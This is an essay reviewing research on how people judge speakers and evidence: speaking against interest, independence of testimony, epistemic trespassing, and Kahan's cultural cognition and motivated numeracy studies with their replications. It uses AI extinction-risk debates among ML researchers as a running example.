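The known sceptic who changes sides has more influence than any other single speaker in the table. He would probably keep quiet even if the claim were true, but his statement is persuasive because he would almost never make it if the claim were false.

Social psychologists have found that speakers are more persuasive when they argue for a position people don't expect them to take. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported in 1966 that a criminal, normally a poor advocate on questions of justice, became persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power. Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken showed in 1978 that the speaker doesn't have to argue against his own interest. If people expect him to take one side because of his background or audience, he persuades them better by taking the other. Since neither his background nor his audience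 explains his position, the most likely remaining explanation is that the facts convinced him.

Much of the argument over company heads is about which row of the table they belong in. An executive who says that his own product could kill everyone appears to be speaking against his interest, which would be a strong reason for the researcher to take notice. But if Ng is right that fear attracts investors and helps to shut out rivals, the warning is an advertisement with a likelihood ratio near 1. The researcher can't settle this from the warning alone, so she needs evidence about what the speaker loses by giving it.

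News of one famous convert is also weak evidence. If 100 prominent sceptics each have a 3% chance of changing sides even when the claim is false, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 95%. The news should therefore raise the researcher's confidence in the claim only from 10% to about 10.5%. The proportion of sceptics who have converted is more informative. She should expect three out of a hundred if the claim is false and thirty out of a hundred if it is true.

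Vested interests have the opposite effect to speaking against interest, and ordinary readers seem to give them little weight. Van Antwerpen and colleagues ran experiments that varied a critic's expertise and vested interest separately. The critic always had the same title as the scientist whose claim he or she called "debatable", but a critic without expertise worked in a different specialty. A vested interest might be a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

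Among the students in the first experiment, the critic's expertise changed trust in the original scientist by 0.39 standard deviations, and the critic's vested interest changed it by 0.15 (6.32 versus 6.05 on a scale from 0 to 10). Vested interests made little difference in the other two samples. So people discount a professor who speaks outside his specialty, but they may give too little weight to a financial stake. But the descriptions were subtle, and many readers may not have noticed a company's name in a 50-word article.

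How much to discount a source for having a stake in the conclusion is an empirical question. The philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company funding. Readers should therefore give little weight to a company's favourable report and more to its rare unfavourable one. Part of the gap may have an innocent cause, such as companies choosing to fund studies of their most promising drugs.

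### When a second voice adds nothing

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) is about how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, the opinions of people who can assess the experts (including the institutions that award their degrees), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He shows why counting the experts on each side often fails, though it looks like the easiest of these to use.

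When two people make the same claim, their joint likelihood ratio is the first speaker's ratio multiplied by a second term:

P(second agrees, given that the first said it and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first said it and it is false)

If the second person is a blind follower, both probabilities are 1 and the term drops out. Even a thousand such followers would leave the researcher's estimate at 31%. Someone who goes along with the first speaker only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. An independent second speaker multiplies the ratio by another 4 and raises the researcher's estimate to 64%.

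Most real cases lie in between. A colleague who usually trusts the first speaker, but checks the reasoning and sometimes finds a mistake, might agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false. His agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5 and raises the researcher's confidence in it to 40%.

Other philosophers dispute how far this principle applies. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that it isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose his authority with good judgement is a problem for it, because the choice itself is some evidence that the authority is reliable. Barnett argues that if anyone could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts as only one opinion.

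The number of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on AI risk is a poor measure of how much evidence it provides. The signature of an ML professor who looked for a flaw in the argument and couldn't find one adds a good deal, while that of a professor who signed because Hinton had signed adds very little. The same is true of reassurance. If a department's junior members think AI risk is silly because its senior members do, their views shouldn't be counted as independent opinions.

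Independence can also make a strange claim more credible than an ordinary one. Bovens and Hartmann's book chapter *Testimony* (2003) discusses reports that are "too odd not to be true". Suppose each witness has a 30% chance of knowing what happened and otherwise picks a story at random. If there are 10 equally likely stories, a story told by one witness is 37% likely to be right. With 100 stories the figure is 31%, because each story was less likely to begin with.

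If a second, independent witness tells the same story, the probability that it is true rises to 76% when there are 10 possible stories and to 95% when there are 100, because two people who were guessing would hardly ever pick the same one out of 100. Extinction through a machine's pursuit of unintended goals is an odd story, and if researchers who had never heard of one another had each arrived at it, its oddness would make their agreement stronger evidence. But advocates have told it in public for many years, so most people who repeat it today heard it somewhere and are not independent witnesses.

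### Experts outside their field

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, gives a general reason to be wary of outsiders. An epistemic trespasser is competent to judge in one field but passes judgement in another where he lacks that competence. Ballantyne's chief example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He argues that people who realise they lack either should become less confident, unless they have one of three defences.

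Experts who make judgements in another field might know that it has nothing relevant to offer, as most people assume about astrology. They might have conclusive evidence from their own field, or their skills might transfer. Ballantyne thinks that these three defences are rarely available, and he draws on psychology for the third. In a 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg, historians and school pupils interpreted documents about a battle in the American Revolution. Historians of other subjects did much better than the pupils but worse than specialists in American history, so their skills transferred only partly. Experts working outside their field are also badly placed to notice their own mistakes, because recognising a mistake takes knowledge of the field.

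A philosopher who makes confident predictions about neural networks fits this description, and so does an ML professor who is confident that no future system could escape human control. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Whether advanced AI could cause human extinction is such a question. The answer depends on how training shapes a system, how fast capabilities will grow, what a capable agent would do to reach its goals, and whether companies and governments would notice in time and act. Nobody is an expert in all of these. Knowing how to train a network answers only part of the question, and most of Field's experts did not know the idea of instrumental convergence.

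The researcher should still weigh speakers differently depending on which part of the question they address. She should give the philosopher little weight on how networks learn and perhaps more on whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Ballantyne's advice also applies to her. If nobody is fully an insider, her own 10% is a trespasser's estimate, and she has reason to treat it as tentative.

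Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* objects that Ballantyne doesn't address who decides who is trespassing. This is a serious worry when the dispute is about whether a field's own work is dangerous, because insiders could rule out their critics by defining the field to exclude them. Goldman makes a related point that the members of a whole discipline may share a bias or overstate their results to protect their funding. A listener who counts only insiders as experts would have trouble detecting either problem.

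Ballantyne writes, "I suspect we must trespass to answer most important questions", and he recommends doing it with a colleague from the other field who can test the answer. A philosopher who has persuaded a working ML researcher to look for errors deserves a smaller discount than one who hasn't. As Ballantyne concedes, an outsider can still pick an unrepresentative colleague, and may not know enough to realise it.

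### When discounting is a mistake

All of this concerns claims the listener has to take on trust. Goldman distinguishes two ways of learning from an expert's argument. A listener may be able to see that the premises are true and support the conclusion, in which case the speaker's identity doesn't matter. Or she may be able to judge only how well the expert argues. She may notice, for example, that one debater answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infer from that who knows more. He warns that quick, smooth answers can come from coaching.

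Laypeople mostly have to judge the performance, but an ML researcher often doesn't. If a philosopher argues that a system trained to earn a reward may end up pursuing something else, the researcher can compare this with what she knows about training, or run an experiment. The 31% ceiling then no longer applies, because it came from her doubts about the speaker, and she is no longer relying on him. If she could check the argument with reasonable effort but dismisses it because a philosopher made it, she is making a mistake whether or not the argument is good, since reading it might have raised her estimate to 40% or lowered it to 2%.

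A researcher can't read everything, and the author's name is a sensible guide to what is worth reading. But skipping an argument for this reason only justifies leaving the question open, not concluding that the argument failed.

Knowing who made an argument is still useful after reading it, because an advocate may have left out the best objections. The source also affects how much a bad argument counts against its conclusion. Hahn and colleagues describe experiments on faint praise, in which a reference letter that says only that a student is punctual and polite can lower the reader's opinion of him, since a referee who knew of anything better would have mentioned it. By the same logic, a weak argument for AI risk counts more against the claim when it comes from a leading expert on the subject than from a newcomer, who may not know the stronger arguments.

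Listeners should also keep revising their judgment of the speaker. A good argument from a stranger is a reason to think better of the stranger, and outsiders and peers can both build a track record by making forecasts. Goldman points out that a layperson can verify an astronomer's skill by waiting for the predicted eclipse. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction this way, but people who make such forecasts usually also make predictions that can be checked within a few years.

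Scientists, however, often rate one another by a quicker method, which Goldman takes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. They compare the other person's opinions with their own. This is reasonable up to a point, and it means that the same claim can make a speaker more credible to one researcher and less credible to another. If the earlier speaker, whom listeners think 60% likely to be reliable, makes the AI risk claim, a researcher who had given the claim a 10% probability should cut her estimate of his reliability to 23%, because he has said something she thinks is probably false. A colleague who had given the claim a 90% probability should raise his estimate of the speaker's reliability to 73%.

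If the speaker then makes a new, unrelated claim, its likelihood ratio is 1.6 for her and 6.4 for her colleague. Both have followed Bayes' rule, and they now disagree about the speaker's credibility as well as the claims. To an experimenter, they look much like two people who listen only to their own side, so it is hard to tell reasonable updating from bias.

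## Does group identity distort how people judge evidence?

The two researchers who reached opposite opinions of the same speaker were both trying to find out whether the claim was true. In his thesis of cultural cognition, Kahan argues that on some disputed risks people also have another aim, and unconsciously give evidence whatever weight keeps them in agreement with the people they depend on. From the outside, this can look just like honest disagreement, and researchers still argue about how common it is.

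### Why anyone would prefer to agree with their friends

Kahan often measures people's values on two scales adapted from the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. The first, from hierarchy to egalitarianism, measures whether people think authority and privilege should depend on a person's place in society. The second, from individualism to communitarianism, measures whether they think people should look after themselves or rely on one another. In American disputes about guns and about environmental and technological risks, hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians tend to take opposite sides. Kahan argues that people who admire private enterprise have a reason to resist news that industry is dangerous, because it would justify restricting industry, while people who think commerce breeds inequality have a reason to welcome the same news.

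These scales overlap with party politics, but people with strong values of this kind are often not very partisan. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, treats values, party and religion as imperfect measures of a shared, unobservable disposition, and recommends using whichever measure predicts best. This makes the theory easy to extend to groups such as ML researchers, whose divisions may have little to do with party, but it also makes it easy to choose an identity that fits the results after seeing them.

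An ordinary voter's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate or on policy. Suppose a better policy would be worth $10,000 to her and her opinion has a one in ten million chance of bringing it about. Being right is then worth a tenth of a cent to her. But if she disagrees with her friends on a question they care about, she may lose their trust, her standing in the community or even some business. Kahan concludes that it can be perfectly rational for her to believe what her friends believe, although the result is disastrous when everyone does it and a country can't agree on the facts.

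This argument applies only when a person's opinion has no practical consequences. A surgeon who is wrong about sterilising instruments will soon find out, and a research director's opinion about whether an AI system is safe to train can affect what happens.

Identity-protective cognition applies to only a few questions. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) points out that Americans don't divide along political lines over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections or whether mobile phones give off dangerous radiation. People risk friendships by changing a belief only when it has become a sign of loyalty to their group. Otherwise, Kahan expects people to follow the best evidence reasonably well, and those who understand science best to do so most successfully.

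### Where the weight of the evidence comes from

Kahan describes the distortion by comparing it with Bayes' rule, which doesn't specify how to determine the likelihood ratio of new evidence. He distinguishes three ways of determining that ratio.

| Process | What sets the likelihood ratio | Response to a lot of good contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating aimed at the truth | Standards that don't depend on what the person already believes | Changes position |
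| Confirmation bias | Agreement with the person's existing belief | Changes slowly or not at all |
| Identity-protective cognition | Agreement with the position of the person's group | Doesn't change unless the group's stake in the question does |

Kahan's example of confirmation bias is a man who is sure that humans aren't warming the planet. When he learns that the US National Academy of Sciences disagrees, he infers that its members know nothing about climate and gives their report no weight. Because he judges evidence by whether it fits his conclusion, no evidence can change his mind. In a post for his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan also describes a milder case, in which someone relies partly on existing beliefs and partly on independent standards. That person eventually gets to the truth, but more slowly.

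Someone engaged in identity-protective cognition would react to the Academy's report in the same way, but for a different reason. Group loyalty produced their original belief and also leads them to dismiss the report, so the belief and the dismissal go together without one causing the other.

One way to separate identity-protective cognition from confirmation bias is to ask about a subject on which people have no opinion yet. They have no existing view to confirm, but their group values might still affect how they react. In experiments on nanotechnology by Kahan and others, participants who read about its risks and benefits were more divided along political or cultural lines than participants who had read nothing. This counts against confirmation bias, in the narrow sense, as the explanation. However, someone who has never heard of nanotechnology may still have opinions about chemical companies,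 regulators and new technology in general, and would be reasonable to use them.

### Judging the expert by the position

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, applied the idea to source credibility. They showed members of the American public a profile of a highly qualified scientist and asked whether he was an expert on the risk of global warming, nuclear waste disposal or gun control. One was Robert Linden, a professor of meteorology at MIT with a Harvard doctorate and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Half of the participants read that the scientist considered the risk high, and half that he considered it low.

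The scientist's qualifications were the same in both versions, but participants' ratings of his expertise depended heavily on whether his position matched the prevailing view among people who shared their values. If people do the same in ordinary life, members of each group will remember the scientists who agree with them as the real experts and conclude that most scientists are on their side. Kahan and his co-authors found that groups with opposed values did disagree about what most scientists think on these issues. Kahan also found that people's opinions about a vaccine depended on whether its advocates seemed to share their values, so people may choose whom to believe on similar grounds.

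But a Bayesian would also rate the scientist by the position he takes. The two researchers did this when the same claim made one of them trust the speaker less and the other trust him more. An experimenter who asked them whether the speaker was an expert would get the same result as Kahan and his co-authors.

People can also rate a speaker lower and still learn from him. The researcher who came to trust the speaker less still moved towards his claim, and she would move further if independent speakers agreed with him. Ratings of expertise don't show whether participants' opinions about the risk also changed.

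If someone suspects that climate scientists all repeat a single unreliable conclusion, a thousand of them will persuade her no more than one does. Her resistance would look like stubborn loyalty to a group, but the cause would be distrust, which might or might not be justified.

### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan and Ellen Peters's team used a harder task, in which there was a correct answer. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results from an invented study. Some participants saw a study of a new skin cream, with these numbers:

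| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The correct method is to compare proportions. Of the people who used the cream, 75 out of 298 (25%) got better, compared with 21 out of 128 (16%) of those who didn't, so people who used the cream were more likely to improve. But most people notice that the largest number is 223, the number of cream users who got worse. It is far larger than the number of users who got better, and larger than the number who got worse without the cream, so the cream appears to do harm. The researchers chose the numbers so that both of these common shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

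Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream really was associated with worse rashes. Two other versions of the table compared crime in cities that had and hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. Each participant saw one of the four tables. All participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, which is the ability and inclination to reason with numbers.

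The researchers wanted to compare two explanations of public disputes about science. If people disagree because they don't understand the evidence, the most numerate liberals and conservatives should both read the gun tables correctly, and so agree. If identity-protective cognition is the cause, numerate people should use their skill only when it helps their side. They should accept the quick answer when it suits their side, as everyone else does, but look again when it is unwelcome and find the mistake, which less numerate people can't do.

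Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% read the skin-cream tables correctly and 57% read the gun tables correctly. Liberals and conservatives did equally well on the skin-cream tables, but participants did better on the gun tables when the right answer suited their politics. In the researchers' statistical model, this advantage was about 25 percentage points for people who answered three numeracy questions correctly and about 45 points for those who answered seven correctly.

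This is the most cited evidence that intelligence makes partisanship worse, and it is quite imprecise. The difference between the two advantages is 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the data are compatible with anything from 4 to 36 points. The participants also saw only one political topic.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) makes a different objection, which would apply even if the numbers were exact. It argues that the process Kahan describes involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning in his own sense of the term. A numerate conservative who checks an unwelcome answer and finds the error has weighed the evidence correctly, while one who accepts a welcome answer without checking has made an ordinary mistake. Neither works out what the table shows and then gives it the wrong weight because of what their friends think. Anybody who checks surprising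 results more carefully than expected ones, as most scientists do, would behave the same way.

### Does skill make it worse?

Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman made an early attempt to replicate the effect and reported in a 2017 conference paper that they had failed. Kahan objected that they had used far fewer people, who varied much less in numeracy and politics than his participants. Sloman conceded that the sample was much smaller and had few conservatives, but replied that each person had done more tasks and that the results had gone in the opposite direction. Their emails appear in *Failure of failure to replicate*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. Andrew Gelman, the statistician who runs the blog, sided with Kahan and thought the new experiment might be too noisy to show much.

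Kahan had a good case. A commenter on the post says the sample was 55 people. If each person read one table, the margin of error on the 20-point difference would have been about 70 points, since precision depends on the square root of the sample size. Several tables per person would have reduced that margin, but probably not to below 20 points.

The same arithmetic applies to Kahan's own study. Even if the true difference were exactly 20 points, an exact replication with another 1,111 people would fail to detect it about three times in ten. A single failed replication would therefore be weak evidence against the effect, and a successful one wouldn't be enough to establish it.

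*Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) tested 746 western Europeans on immigration, grouping them by Kahan's two scales of values instead of by party. It reported that the motivated numeracy effect replicated, but without extra polarisation among the most numerate participants. Other researchers count this as a failed replication, since the extra polarisation is what made the original result surprising. The two sides disagree because "motivated numeracy" can mean either that people misread unwelcome numbers or that more numerate people do so more.

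Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published their plan for collecting and analysing the data in advance, so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) judged that study's evidence mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, where they reviewed earlier replication attempts before running their own. They counted one independent success (in Australia), six failures and three mixed results. They didn't weight the studies by size or quality, and the failures include Ballarini and Sloman's small experiment, so the tally makes the evidence against Kahan look more decisive than it was at the time.

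Kahan had argued that only a sample resembling the American public was suitable. He rejects paid online workers, for example, because conservatives who do such work may differ from other conservatives. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel that a research organisation had drawn at random from US households, and checked with one of the original researchers that this was representative enough. They used Kahan's numbers and assigned each participant to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

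Participants were 9.3 percentage points (plus or minus about 4) more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. More numerate people also did better, but by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics. The extra polarisation that Kahan's theory predicts among more numerate people was close to zero.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. People with below-average numeracy did 19 points better when the correct answer was politically welcome, while those with above-average numeracy did only 2 points better. But each topic had only about 470 participants, so this could easily be due to chance. Taxation was the only topic with a pattern like Kahan's, and that could also be due to chance. The result across all five topics is much more informative, and is the best single test so far of whether numeracy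 makes partisans more biased.

Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind over bias*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. In their study, 504 people in the UK rated almost 5,000 news messages between them, and favoured messages that suited their views on both political and non-political topics. The study also measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to stop and check an answer that seems obvious, and inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an automatic response. Both were at most weakly related to the bias. On political topics, people who reflected more were probably slightly less biased, the opposite of what Kahan's theory predicts, and the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

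### Bias or different starting points?

Stagnaro and colleagues still found that people interpreted numbers more accurately when they welcomed the result, but group loyalty may not have been the cause.

Kahan explains why unbiased people can appear biased. He imagines an experiment in which three Democrats and three Republicans read a study suggesting that humans are causing global warming. All six agree that this result is three times as likely if humans are responsible as if they aren't. But two of them, Ron and Rose, read the study before the experiment and have already taken it into account, so reading it again should not change their views.

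| Person | Chance that humans are responsible, before | Likelihood ratio applied | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donny (Democrat) | 67% | 3 | 86% |
| Dave (Democrat) | 91% | 3 | 97% |
| Daphne (Democrat) | 33% | 3 | 60% |
| Rita (Republican) | 1% | 3 | 3% |
| Ron (Republican) | 9% | 1 | 9% |
| Rose (Republican) | 67% | 1 | 67% |

The average gap between the parties grows from 38 to 55 percentage points. A poll that counted only the people who think humans are probably responsible would show the Democrats going from two out of three to all three, while the Republicans stayed at one. Everyone treated the evidence fairly, even though the poll makes it look as if Democrats accepted it and Republicans refused it. Polarisation after reading the same study therefore isn't evidence of bias by itself.

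To separate the effect of identity from that of previous beliefs, Kahan keeps the evidence the same and changes only what it means for people's identities. In one experiment, participants watched a film of a demonstration and judged whether the protesters had blocked or screamed at passers-by. The researchers told some participants that the protesters opposed abortion and others that they supported gay rights. People with opposed values saw different behaviour in the same film, as did people with the same values who were told of different causes. Kahan argues that previous beliefs about the event cannot explain these differences because the participants had never heard of it.

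But they may have had beliefs about how such protesters usually behave. Someone who thinks that anti-abortion demonstrators often harass women will reasonably interpret an unclear scene accordingly. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made the general point that when an experimenter changes a study's conclusion from welcome to unwelcome, or attributes a message to the other party, this affects not only people's motives but also how well the message fits their existing beliefs and how much they trust the source. Random assignment shows that the change made a difference, but not that it did so through the desire to protect an identity.

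In *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019), James Druckman and Mary McGrath argue that the evidence on climate change opinions fits people who want to be accurate but find different sources credible about as well as it fits people who want to defend a position. A Republican who trusts an oil company's geologist more than a university's may care about accuracy but be badly informed about which of them is reliable. A messenger they trust could help someone who distrusts the source, while someone protecting a friendship would need to see that their friends would accept a change of view.

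Stagnaro and colleagues dealt with part of this by adjusting for participants' earlier beliefs about the topic. People were 6 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer agreed with those beliefs. Political identity still made a difference of 8 points after the adjustment, down from 9, which is a point in Kahan's favour. But a survey answer is a rough measure of what someone believes and how strongly, and any part of the belief that it misses will show up as an effect of identity. The adjustment also did not cover trust, although trust probably matters less for a table of numbers than for a named scientist.

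Kahan's best reply comes from an experiment that he and his co-authors reported in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, which tried to change the stakes without changing the evidence. The participants were 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Before judging evidence on climate change, some read about geoengineering (large-scale technical methods of cooling the planet), while others read about the need for stricter limits on emissions. People who favoured free markets found the evidence for global warming more convincing after reading about geoengineering, which would reduce the need for limits on industry. People suspicious of markets found it less convincing after reading about geoengineering than after reading about stricter limits.

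The experiment is hard to explain by confirmation bias alone. The choice of remedy has no bearing on whether the planet is warming, so it should have made no difference if prior beliefs about warming were the only influence. Trust might explain the result, since a reader who suspects climate scientists of campaigning for regulation may suspect them less after hearing of a remedy that involves less regulation, much as listeners believe speakers who take an unexpected position. Even so, the participants' reaction to the evidence depended on what accepting it would commit them to, which wouldn't matter to a reader who cared only about the truth.

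Partisans don't always differ in how well they read evidence on a politically divisive subject. Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 Democrats and Republicans tables of the same kind about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Americans were bitterly divided over all of these, but the two parties read the tables about equally well. Perhaps the participants had seen so many pandemic statistics that they treated these as routine, or perhaps the effect is smaller and less reliable than the well-known experiments suggest. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, but it shows that partisan disagreement over a subject isn't enough to predict that partisans will misread data about it.

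### People usually move in the same direction

Other researchers have studied whether and how people's opinions change after they read an argument, regardless of what they think of it. In the classic study, from 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students for and against the death penalty summaries of research on whether it deters murder. The summaries described the same methods for both conclusions. Students thought the research that agreed with them was better, and afterwards both sides said they were more confident in their original views. For decades, psychologists cited this as proof that balanced evidence polarizes people.

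Lord and his colleagues relied on students' own reports that their views had become stronger, rather than comparing the students' opinions with those of people who had read nothing. As Kahan acknowledges, students who had just announced their position may have felt obliged to say that the opposing evidence hadn't influenced them.

The political scientist Alexander Coppock has run experiments that randomly assign people to read an argument or not, then compare the groups' opinions. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) he concludes that people on opposite sides of an issue usually move towards the argument by similar amounts, so they still disagree but don't move further apart. He calls this pattern persuasion in parallel, and others call it parallel updating.

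In one of these experiments, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) gave people newspaper opinion pieces arguing for particular policies. The articles moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. Democrats, Republicans and independents moved by similar amounts. One of the two samples consisted of people in influential professional positions, and the articles persuaded them only slightly less than the ordinary online participants in the other sample. The study is closer than most identity research to a test of how scientists judge claims about their own field, though it didn't test that directly.

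Kahan's Bayesian model predicts parallel updating when everyone gives the evidence the same weight. Donny goes from 67% to 86% and Rita from 1% to 3%, because each multiplies the odds by three. A pure form of identity-protective cognition predicts that Rita won't move, or will move in the opposite direction. Coppock's experiments are strong evidence against that pure form on ordinary political topics.

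Coppock's results do not rule out a milder distortion. Suppose one group treats a study as having a likelihood ratio of 3, and another group treats it as 2 because it dislikes the conclusion. If a person from each group starts at 50%, they will end at 75% and 67%. Both move in the same direction, and the difference between them would be hard to detect in a small experiment. So the results are compatible with the 9-point gap that Stagnaro and colleagues found in reading tables. People can read unwelcome data less carefully than welcome data and still be persuaded by a clear but unwelcome argument.

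### How well the claims have held up

The claim that groups judge the same evidence differently is well supported. Researchers have found this in the United States, Britain and western Europe, using tables of numbers, news messages and scientists' profiles. The best estimate of the effect's size comes from Stagnaro and colleagues, who found a gap of about 9 points in accuracy in a large sample, much smaller than Kahan's original experiment implied. The gap also depends on the subject, as the pandemic study shows.

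The idea that groups judge evidence differently because their members want to protect their identity is plausible but unproven. The main evidence for it is the geoengineering experiment and the gap that remained after Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for prior beliefs. Experimenters can't assign people to a lifelong group, and almost anything they do to make evidence threatening to a group also makes it less believable to that group's members. When an ML researcher rejects a warning that her colleagues also reject, her rejection alone doesn't show whether she is protecting her place among them or has learned from them whom to trust and what is probable.

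The claim that skill makes the distortion worse is probably false as a general rule. It depends mainly on an imprecise result about one topic, which one independent study supports, and the largest direct test found no such effect. Kahan never expected expertise to be harmful everywhere, and his study of judges suggests that professional training can protect people when they decide questions within their profession. Fluency with data is therefore no reason to expect ML researchers to be unusually partisan about AI risk. It doesn't fully protect people either, because numerate people in Stagnaro and colleagues' sample read all the tables better but had as large a gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers as everyone else.

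## Do people listen better to their own group?

If people weigh evidence partly by what their group thinks, an argument should persuade them more when a member of that group makes it. Kahan and his co-workers tested this in 2007 with the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Some public health experts wanted every American girl to have the vaccine by the age of 12. The researchers expected hierarchical individualists to see danger in this proposal, because it seemed to condone sex outside traditional rules and overrode individual choice. They expected egalitarian communitarians to see mainly the benefits.

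The participants were 1,538 American adults. One group gave their opinions without reading any arguments, and another first read a short case for the plan and a short case against it, both by unnamed policy experts. The remaining 1,032 read the same two cases, each beside a photograph of an invented professor and a list of his books. Titles such as *The War on American Manhood* and *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia* made the professors' values plain, and the researchers had checked this by asking other people to guess how each man would answer the values questionnaire. The researchers randomly chose which two of the four professors each participant saw and which side each professor took.

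| What participants read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Both cases, by unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Both cases, each by the professor one would expect | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
| Both cases, by professors equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Both cases, with the professors on unexpected sides | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

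The scores run from 1 to 4, and a higher score means people saw more risk relative to benefit. They are estimates from the researchers' statistical model for a typical member of each group.

Reading the arguments alone widened the gap between the groups, and the gap was widest when each group's own kind of professor defended the side that group already leaned towards. When the professors swapped sides, the gap shrank to its size among people who had read nothing, although both groups saw more risk than those people did.

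The professor's identity made a moderate difference to any one reader. Going from the most to the least congenial pairing shifted a hierarchical individualist's opinion by about a third of a point. The participants' values and the professors' identities together accounted for only 7% of the variation in opinions, so most of the disagreement had other causes. The groups in the first two rows answered in April and those in the last three in August, so random assignment supports comparisons within each set of rows but not between them.

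Kahan and his co-workers preferred debates in which people of varied values argue on both sides to recruiting unlikely advocates, though they estimated that such debates still left a gap of 0.50. They pointed to Texas, where in 2007 Governor Rick Perry, a conservative Republican, ordered the first compulsory vaccination programme for schoolgirls in the United States. Conservative opposition seemed to be softening until it emerged that Merck, which made the only approved vaccine, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The state legislature then overturned his order. Perry shared his audience's values, but the contribution gave them another explanation for his position.

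### When the party has already spoken

Political parties allow a tougher test, because a party can back something its members would normally dislike. In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) gave 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare a fabricated newspaper report about a proposed state benefit scheme. One version of the scheme was at least as generous as any real one, paying almost $800 a month to a family with one child, plus full medical insurance and two years of college tuition. The other was at least as harsh as any real one, paying $250 a month and stopping for good after 18 months. The report also said that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the scheme, or the reverse, and quoted a politician from each side.

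On a scale from 1 to 7, liberals rated the scheme 5.46 when Democrats backed it and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 without. These differences are more than two standard deviations, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for a credible source in the experiments that Kumkale and colleagues pooled. Liberals were no more likely than conservatives to favour the generous version.

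In a second experiment with 54 liberals, students whose report didn't mention the parties preferred the generous scheme to the harsh one, 4.75 to 3.31. When Democrats backed the harsh scheme and Republicans the generous one, students preferred the harsh one, 5.00 to 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as closely as the others did. A third experiment found the mirror image among conservatives, who saw both schemes side by side.

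According to the two-route theories, people lean on a cue like this when they can't or won't think about the content. But the conservatives who knew the parties' positions followed their party even though they said they had read just as carefully as those who didn't know them, and remembered about as many details. They may be the exception that Kumkale and colleagues allowed for, people who want acceptance from the speaker's group.

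The students didn't recognize their party's influence, or wouldn't admit it. When Cohen asked what had shaped their opinions, they rated the influence of the proposal's details at 5.71 out of 7, their own philosophy of government at 5.88, and what the typical Democrat or Republican believes at 3.25. Other liberals read the percentages but no politicians' quotes, and answered anonymously in sealed envelopes. They also followed their party, yet reported no more influence from it than students who had seen no party positions. So people who say they judged an argument on its merits may be sincere and still wrong.

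Following a party can be sensible. A liberal who reads that nearly all House Democrats support a policy may infer that it has merits a short news report left out. Cohen argues for a deeper effect, in which the group's position changes what people understand the policy to be, much as attributing a quotation to Lenin may change what readers understand by "a little rebellion". His evidence for this is mixed. In the third experiment, he expected the party's backing to make students list more favourable thoughts about a policy, but it didn't. In the fourth, he found that it changed what they assumed about the policy's factual features and moral meaning.

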